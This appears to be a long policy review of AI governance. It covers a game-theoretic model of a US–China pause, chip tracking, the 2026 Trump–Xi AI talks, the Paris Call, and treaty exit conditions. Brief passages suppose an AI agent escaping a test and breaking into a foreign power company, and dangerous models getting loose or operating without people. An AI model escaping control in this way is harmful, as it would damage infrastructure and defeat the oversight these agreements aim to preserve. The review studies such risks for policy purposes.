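- If one gets away with cheating, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The agreement works as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a secret advance. The follower accepts, or both race.
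2. Each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring, then pauses or secretly advances.
3. If one cheats, inspectors find out within the response time *w* with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ.
4. If they find out in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. It has a reason to, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6.

To deter cheating, the monitoring has to make the gamble no better than complying:

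e⁻ᵐʷ × 3.2 + (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5, so *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

To get both countries to join, it also has to be cheap enough that pausing beats racing:

2.5 − 27*m* ≥ 1.0, so *m* ≤ 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if *w*, the follower's catch-up time, is at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months. It falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, a pause with enough monitoring to deter cheating is worth less to a country than racing. At month 24, for example, a country would get 0.7 from such a pause and 1.0 from racing.

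This example assumes a planned pause of 36 months, an instant restart, and 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
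| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's time to respond also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | It can't start |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring, the growth of compute, and how evenly matched the two countries are all matter a great deal, while the length of full-speed development hardly matters. Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so cheating is less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring.

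### How far to trust the result

Gan's figure of 18.9 months relies on other people's judgments of the lead, the catch-up time and the risk of a race, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the figure is not a forecast. The general conclusion that growing compute shortens the time countries have to respond is more reliable, because it holds in every variation that gives them some time at the start.

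The figures for the cost of monitoring are also invented. Rodriguez and Cox, in an account of Plan A, report that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. That is little compared with what companies spend on AI, so money may not be the main obstacle. But Gan leaves out the harm of revealing secrets to a rival, which could matter more to a government than the expense.

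Fear of catastrophe can weaken the agreement. In the game, a race carries a 40% risk, but in the baseline simulation the risk is 80%. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would rather wait than restart, so the follower would have no reason to fear getting caught cheating. Once safety research had made a restart less dangerous, the pause could hold, from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader carried only a 25% risk, the threat to restart would be believable from the beginning, but the pause would be worth so little that neither country would pay for much monitoring, and it could hold only until month 0.1.

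Gan's standard of deterrence is also too low for a treaty meant to prevent extinction. At the start of the pause, the cheapest adequate monitoring would catch only 32% of secret advances in time. That would make cheating unprofitable for a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a reckless government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 0.25 findings a month, 4.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

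The benefits of the pause depend on what happens afterwards. The risk for a two-year pause is 7% if the first country to reach *F* = 1 ends the danger from both projects, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone. If the other project remains dangerous until it also finishes, the risk is 79%.

Overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive either. In Gan's baseline, the leader still reaches *F* = 1 first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. A breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

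### Whether to stop building chips too

If compute stopped growing, governments would keep the same amount of time to respond to a breakout. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* recommends starting with a ban on new chip factories and computing capacity while software improves slowly. Under Plan A, compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast. At that rate, a breakout would go 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. By then, a year's progress would take about 15 hours, so inspectors who needed a few days to notice would be too late.

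The drawback is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and may also produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first because governments could allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies already depended on.

Extra compute might reduce the danger in some cases. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that an early pause by one company can lower the total risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because the company restarts with more compute and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. The result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger per month. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, as Forethought fears, the benefit could disappear.

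### How governments could lose the option to act

Barnett's objective is to keep governments able to restrain AI in case they later want to. The paper describes 15 ways they could lose that ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new chips come from too many places | Cheats learn to fool the monitoring |
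| Thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases or steals one; one that can operate without people gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; war or new powers make a US–China deal harder | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish violations |

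Most entries in the first column involve knowledge or software, which nobody can reliably take back. Governments can at least try to collect chips, and a new leader may accept inspections that the last one refused.

These problems can also make each other worse. If developers learn to train large models across many small sites, each unregistered chip becomes more useful to anyone violating an agreement. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this, and cites one group that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

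Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. China's government could presumably find most of these chips, but it would also have to convince the United States that it had declared them all.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten study the smallest cluster that inspectors could find. Their summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that a pause is probably enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This threshold could be higher if the owners actively hide the cluster.

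At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the cluster could get the same result in about 97 days. The smuggled chips would be enough for 66 such clusters.

Tracking a high percentage of chips may not be enough. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, 300,000 of them would remain untraced.

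### Why a trained model is harder to contain than a training run

A government can stop a large training run by cutting the power to a data centre. Once a dangerous model exists, the government has to stop anyone anywhere from running a copy for as long as the model remains dangerous.

Training creates many copies of a model, because developers run it on many chips at once and save versions along the way. At one gigabit per second, somebody could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. The developer may want to keep a secret copy, and could extract one more easily than an outsider could. Even if inspectors started watching the company on the day they learned of the model, they couldn't rule out that somebody had already copied it.

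If somebody trained a dangerous model before an agreement was made, governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run it. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would let people own without monitoring, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of today's leading open models. An agreement made after such a model was trained might therefore need a much stricter hardware limit than one made before.

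Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build a model that could, or do either after being modified. Barnett treats the models of mid-2026 as safe enough to keep running, but this is debatable because Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by then. If that counts as substantial help in building a dangerous successor, governments may have already missed the easiest time to act.

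### What governments could do now

Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation:

- Find existing chips, crack down on smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location before they will work. Encourage small buyers to rent computing power over the internet instead of owning chips.
- Keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections.
- Develop ways to tell training from ordinary use that can withstand tampering by a government.
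- Make AI companies report their models' abilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could also station inspectors inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.
- Exchange information with rivals, especially between the United States and China, about where the big data centres are and what the companies' unreleased models can do.

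The think tank IFP also wants the United States and China to prepare verification measures together and describes the aim as creating "option value" for international cooperation.

None of this stops any AI development, so it gives safety researchers no extra time. A pause does give them time, but in Gan's model the two countries have to use it before the agreement becomes too expensive to police. Preparation could make a later pause last longer. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds 13 months to the pause, and cutting the time needed to restart from two months to zero adds eight months.

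Delaying a pause could also shorten the time it can hold. If China does more of its own research in the meantime, it will depend less on diffusion and could catch up with a paused leader sooner. A pause that could have held for 19 months might then not be worth starting.

Barnett says the preparations would cost relatively little but gives no figures. Company reports would presumably be cheap. Discouraging small buyers from owning chips would be harder on universities and start-ups and would give the largest cloud companies more control over who can use AI.

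Whether preparation is worthwhile also depends on the risk of abuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government will later want to restrain AI, and that being able to do so would then be worth 100. Preparation costs 2 and raises the chance that restraint is still feasible from 30% to 60%. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, for a net gain of 4. But some future government might misuse the system prepared for this, doing harm worth 50. A 5% chance of misuse reduces the net gain to 1.5, and a 10% chance turns it into a net loss of 1.

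### Whether preparation would lead to restriction

Opponents have some reason to see chip tracking as the first step towards a ban. In a 2026 summary of its research, MIRI, where Barnett works, says the only path without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. A government that wanted only the option of a ban would build much the same system.

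The system could also serve other purposes. If a chip has to prove its location in order to work, whoever runs the checks may be able to disable a foreign company's computers during a trade dispute. Inspectors who know what every large data centre is doing would learn a lot about the companies that use it.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build the capacity to regulate competently while avoiding overregulation in the short term. They argue that this capacity takes a long time to build, so governments that wait until the risks are clear may have too little time left to build it. Carlsmith worries that badly planned restraint could provoke a backlash with no gain in safety, but still thinks countries should try hard to become able to slow AI.

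Barnett thinks governments should act early because nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return in advance. That is a good reason to start tracking chips, but the same argument could justify almost any restriction at any time, because nobody can show that the point isn't near. Governments therefore need a separate rule for when they may use the system. A law could let inspectors collect information straight away but require a vote in the legislature before anyone could order a halt or disable a chip. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response if a company were about to finish training a dangerous model.

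## What governments have agreed to aim at: the 2026 US–China talks and the Paris Call

In 2026 the United States and China began to exchange some of the information that Barnett wants them to share. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in major military decisions, but they did not agree to any cap, pause or slowdown.

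The main objective of the US–China talks was to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, it could do damage that neither government wanted, and Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack. Preventing this fits the first of Schelling and Halperin's aims for arms control, which is to avoid a war that neither side wants.

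### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The concern at the Beijing meeting was misuse. According to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent thought China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI.

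The two governments also announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but they meant different things by it, according to Liu's comparison of their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026). The White House presented a package of deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship.

The Washington meeting produced the firmest commitment. Both governments confirmed they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that outperform humans at everything.

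Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

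It is harder to establish what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day, Bessent described an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi calls for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. It does record a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so the absence of any joint position on AI suggests China considers that discussion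 less settled than the United States does.

Bessent's description also leaves unclear which decisions the rule covers and how much human involvement it requires. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the interview he spoke first of "any military decisions" and later only of major operations. A drone that chose its own targets would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second. A person can also be involved without deciding much. For example, an officer who has to approve 200 AI-selected targets in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each.

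According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer statement in Lima in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each side wants

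In Washington, Xi said that the United States and China had both the ability and the responsibility to ensure human control of AI, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). This aim does not necessarily require building less AI, and Xi named no limit on capability. China also complains that American export controls hold back its companies.

Trump's position changed slightly during the autumn. Before the September talks, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management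 but that the United States opposed robust regulation, Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). This leaves room for guardrails that do little to slow the United States in its race with China.

Neither government wants to become less competitive. Before the September summit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. According to Bessent, China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to develop its own.

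ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a competitive tool to take aggressive action together. As in Carlsmith's example of countries A and B, shared fear may not be enough to prevent a race.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

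Some leading American developers joined the Paris Call even though their government did not. Their participation could be useful, because companies usually learn of an accident before any government does. But the Call lets each company decide when testing is appropriate, so its testing commitment does not constrain them much.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This is more ambitious than the Paris Call, but it is only a proposal, and the American government had already rejected the general idea. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science official, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

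Other countries could adopt a framework without the United States. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that had them took part. An AI framework without the United States and China would similarly leave out most of the companies it was supposed to oversee.

| Meeting or text | What it aims at | Who has accepted it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
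| Beijing, May | Keeping non-state groups from exploiting powerful models | The US and China, by the American account | The content of the protocol |
| Washington, September | Warning each other of AI incidents | The US and China | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | Keeping people involved in military decisions; "minimum guardrails" | The US and China, by the American account | What either phrase requires |
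| Paris Call, November | Outside testing and shared alerts | Six countries and ten companies | When testing is appropriate |
| Guterres's proposal, November | A global framework with independent oversight | Nobody yet | Almost everything |

### Why warnings are easier to agree on than caps

A warning channel leaves both countries as capable as before, while a cap requires the leading country to give up some of its lead or the follower to give up hope of catching up. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says the dialogue is meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, both of which the United States can do while trying to stay ahead.

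Cheating also does less harm with a warning channel than with a cap. A rival that secretly breaks a cap may gain a decisive advantage, while one that fails to send a warning leaves the other country roughly where it would have been without the channel. Governments can therefore set up a channel before they have inspectors and argue later about what to report, whereas a cap has no effect until they agree on a number.

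A government may still prefer to send no warning and hope that nobody traces the damage. Sending one means admitting that a company in its country lost control of a model, and may also reveal a software flaw that the other side could exploit.

### What the hotline did

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the direct line, a teleprinter link that opened that August.

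The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Soviet ships in the area could watch the planes, so Moscow could check what he said.

Whether the hotline led to limits on weapons is much less clear. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban less than two months after the hotline agreement, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. The missile crisis probably made both agreements easier to reach. The first treaties limiting US and Soviet strategic missiles came only in 1972. By the usual estimates, the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,200 warheads to about 14,500 in the meantime.

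Two other changes did more to make the 1972 limits possible. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so limits would no longer leave it permanently behind, and each side could count the other's missile silos from space. An AI incident channel would provide neither parity nor a way to count chips. The exchange of testing methods seems more likely to lead to limits, because two governments that trusted the same test could eventually use it to decide which models to stop. But nine years would be a long wait for a cap if Clark is right that an AI will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028.

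A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The Biden administration held only one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. The new channel could lapse just as easily during a dispute over Taiwan, when the two countries would need it most.

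### Whether a pact can work without trust

Bessent argues that competition does not have to affect the military agreement, because keeping a person involved in major operations has nothing to do with who is ahead. More generally, rivals can keep an agreement without trusting each other if each benefits from keeping it or can see when the other breaks it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Each had good reason to comply, since the other would see the launch anyway and might mistake it for an attack.

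A warning can help even when the sender might be lying. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent in a power company's network, and Beijing initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington sent it on purpose. Suppose also that Washington sends a warning in 90% of accidents and a false warning in half of its deliberate attacks.

- If Washington has sent a warning, the chance that the attack is deliberate falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.72) ≈ 12%.
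- If it has not, the chance rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.08) ≈ 56%.

So the channel makes Beijing calmer when a warning arrives but more suspicious when none does. That suspicion is dangerous if American companies overlook their own accidents, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its break-ins. If Washington could warn Beijing of only half of real accidents, Beijing would learn nothing from a warning, because the chance of a deliberate attack would be 20% with or without one. The channel therefore depends on companies detecting accidents quickly and reporting them to their own governments.

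Washington can also make its warnings more believable by sending them before Beijing has noticed the intrusion, because a real attacker would want to stay hidden. It can also include details that Chinese engineers can check, such as which servers the agent used.

The military understanding is harder to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launched usually can't tell whether a person or an AI made the decision. Commanders have their own reasons to keep control in peacetime. But in a war, a side that expected to lose because its officers were too slow would be tempted to let AI decide, and its opponent might do the same if it only suspected that this had happened.

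A cap would need much more checking, but governments can agree to that even when they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted inspectors because of their distrust. Under the missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The US–China talks have not yet produced anything similar for data centres.

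### Whether modest agreements crowd out stronger ones

A small agreement can make a larger one less likely by relieving the pressure for it. The partial test ban is the best example. It stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where tests had spread radioactive fallout and alarmed the public, but let them continue underground. To win over the military and the Senate, President John F. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. Public protests then faded, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Countries did not finish negotiating a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has still not taken effect.

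But the United States and the Soviet Union may not have been able to agree on a complete ban in 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. Without the partial ban, they might have kept testing in the atmosphere while they argued. The partial ban prevented a complete one only if public pressure would eventually have forced them to compromise on inspections.

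The same uncertainty applies to AI. In September, France did not join 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing before release. Seven weeks later it signed the Paris Call, which calls for testing only "where appropriate". The weaker text may have let France appear to act without accepting mandatory testing. But OpenAI and Anthropic might not have signed a text that required it, and outside testers may learn things from voluntary access that make a later law easier to write.

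The Paris Call seems more likely than the US–China channel to crowd out stronger measures. A promise to test models when appropriate addresses the same problem as a testing law, so governments can present it as a substitute. A warning channel serves a different purpose and would be needed even under a strict cap, because existing models could still escape or malfunction, and governments would need a way to tell each other that it was an accident.

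## When limits should end: exit conditions for each objective

The United States and China can keep a warning channel open indefinitely because it places little burden on them. A cap on AI becomes a greater burden on its members the longer it lasts, so governments will probably want to know how it ends before they sign. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, compares the ways they could end a cap.

### The agreement Finke has in mind

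Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement that caps training compute, as MIRI's draft does. Some countries with much less capacity to build frontier AI stay outside. No member has the technical means to halt another's AI projects, so a government that cheats mainly risks its reputation. Finke chose these pessimistic assumptions to show that the plan could still work under them. The parties would relax the limit by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would in effect end the agreement.

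Finke judges each possible relaxation condition by four criteria:

- accuracy, or whether developers can meet the condition only once the danger has really fallen;
- verifiability, or whether every party can tell that they have met it;
- sovereignty, or whether a government that changes its mind has a lawful way out;
- precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke gives the most weight to accuracy, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when fear led them to accept inspections they would otherwise have resented. It also assumes that they expect large economic gains from AI, which gives them a reason to end the limit as soon as it is safe.

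### Seven possible conditions

| What would relax or end the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the text, so all parties have to consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, which let one country leave | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
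| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness (safety research and society's defences) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The most important rating is the high one for preparedness's accuracy, because preparedness is the only condition that directly measures whether people have dealt with the danger. A limit with a fixed end date expires whether or not anybody has done the safety research, and companies that expect it to lapse can spend the time preparing to race. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. If that continued through a five-year cap, the largest site would end up about 380 times as powerful as at the start. Growth would probably slow if nobody could use the chips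 for bigger training runs, but training runs could still grow abruptly once the cap ended.

Finke gives an absence of incidents a medium accuracy rating, which seems generous. The cap would keep the most dangerous models from existing, so a few years without incidents from weaker models would be weak evidence of what would happen without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. Malicious actors were already behind 211 of the 370 incidents that one database counted in 2025.

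A global AI project has a different weakness. If the treaty requires a particular country to take part, that country can keep everyone else under the cap by refusing to join.

The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to accuracy. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, equal weights for all four criteria give a fixed date 9 points and preparedness 8. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, in Finke's order, give a fixed date 19 points and preparedness 23.

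### Five years to write the conditions

Finke's recommendation combines a date with a test that nobody has written yet:

1. The cap takes effect immediately and lasts five years.
2. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it. They have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society.
3. If the parties accept the conditions, the cap rises as developers and governments meet them.
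4. If the parties can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
5. A country can leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The model is the ozone treaties. In the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, governments promised to study the problem, share what they learned and act against activities "should it be found" that these damaged the ozone layer. They left specific controls to later protocols and agreed on the first, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has required the parties to assess those controls at least every four years since 1990. Finke reverses this order, starting with the limit and leaving the conditions for later, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

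Finke's organisation would have a harder job than the ozone negotiators did. It would have to invent its own measure of safety, whereas scientists could measure ozone directly and no chemical company could change the reading. It also might not get a warning as hard to dismiss as the Antarctic ozone hole, which British researchers reported two months after governments adopted the ozone convention.

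The fourth step may be the weakest. The agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree on something else, so a government that wants to race only has to reject every proposal. Finke suggests that the consent of a smaller group of parties could be enough, but this wouldn't help if the United States or China refused. The parties could instead keep the cap in force until they agree to change it. That would prevent a premature end, but a government that liked the cap for other reasons, such as holding back a rival, could block every increase.

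An extension may not preserve cooperation either. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by five years, but Russia suspended its participation two years later.

Algorithmic progress would also allow more capable AI to be developed under the same cap, even if nobody voted to raise it. Under a treaty meant to prevent extinction, the organisation would therefore need the power to lower the cap while it was still working out when to raise it.

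### How earlier limits ended

None of the treaties in Finke's survey specifies an achievement that would end it. Their exit provisions mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has served its purpose.

| Treaty | How long it was to last | How a country could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, then until somebody ended it | Two years' notice, which ended the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
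| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then whatever a majority decided | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The parties made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Indefinitely | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |

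The Washington treaty is the best precedent for a fixed term. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), kept it in force until 31 December 1936, and after that only if no party had given notice by 31 December 1934. Hull's *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) confirmed that the American government received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934. This was two days before the deadline, so the treaty ended on the earliest date it could. Finke writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty didn't last that long.

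Japan objected to its lower rank under the treaty, which allowed it 315,000 tons of capital ships, the largest warships, and allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* says that Japan wanted to abolish these ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice to end the treaty, but none would. Hull replied that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal navies. The powers then had two years to find a compromise. They had already planned a conference for 1935, but Japan walked out of it.

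If an AI agreement has a fixed term, a country in second place may accept a cap that preserves its rival's lead for a few years, then leave at the first opportunity. If the United States wants China to renew, it will probably have to offer better terms before the first period ends.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) shows how easily a government can use an open-ended withdrawal clause. Each side could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left six months later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which were parties to the treaty. Finke wants a withdrawal clause for a similar reason, in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch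 up.

North Korea found a weakness in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period, which is three months according to UNODA's *Text of the Treaty* (Finke gives six). It announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended the announcement a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003 it argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI treaty could prevent this by making a country that suspends its notice start the full period again.

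Regular reviews might give unhappy members an alternative to leaving. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference on new technology eight years after it took effect, but eight years would be far too long to wait for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for a review every three years, though its governing body can change the thresholds at any time. Miotti proposes that governments reconsider the thresholds every year.

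### Where the four months come from

Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. To stay ahead, members need to be free of the cap by the time the data centre opens, so the notice period for withdrawal should be no longer than construction takes. The fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months, but developers have completed a smaller frontier data centre in about four, and Finke chooses the shorter time. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

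The four-month site is presumably Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days inside a closed Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Other companies took around 15 months to build large training clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that sites of a gigawatt or more take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI normally allows another 150 days to fit it out and install the chips. Most outsiders would therefore need much longer than four months.

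The calculation assumes that members notice the project on its first day. If they notice after two months and the outsider matches xAI's speed, the new data centre will open two months before they can respond. The calculation also assumes a cap close to what one frontier data centre can do. Under MIRI's much lower cap, 1,000 H100s could finish the largest permitted run in about 12 days, and an outsider could install that many in an existing building, so no practical notice period would be short enough.

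A short notice period also helps a member that simply wants to race, because its chips are already in place. To prevent this, MIRI's draft requires a year's notice and the surrender of large clusters, but under Finke's assumptions nobody could enforce the surrender. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Alternatively, the members could raise the cap together as soon as they find an outsider's data centre, so that nobody has to leave to keep up.

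### What would show that the danger had passed

The MIRI draft suggests four conditions for lifting its limits:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

Leaders could add conditions on unemployment, concentration of power and instability between states. The draft doesn't define "strong" or say how many years are enough, but it allows for a halt lasting decades and warns that five years might be too short. It also says leaders might end the halt before any of the conditions were met, if they came to fear a secret project more than their own.

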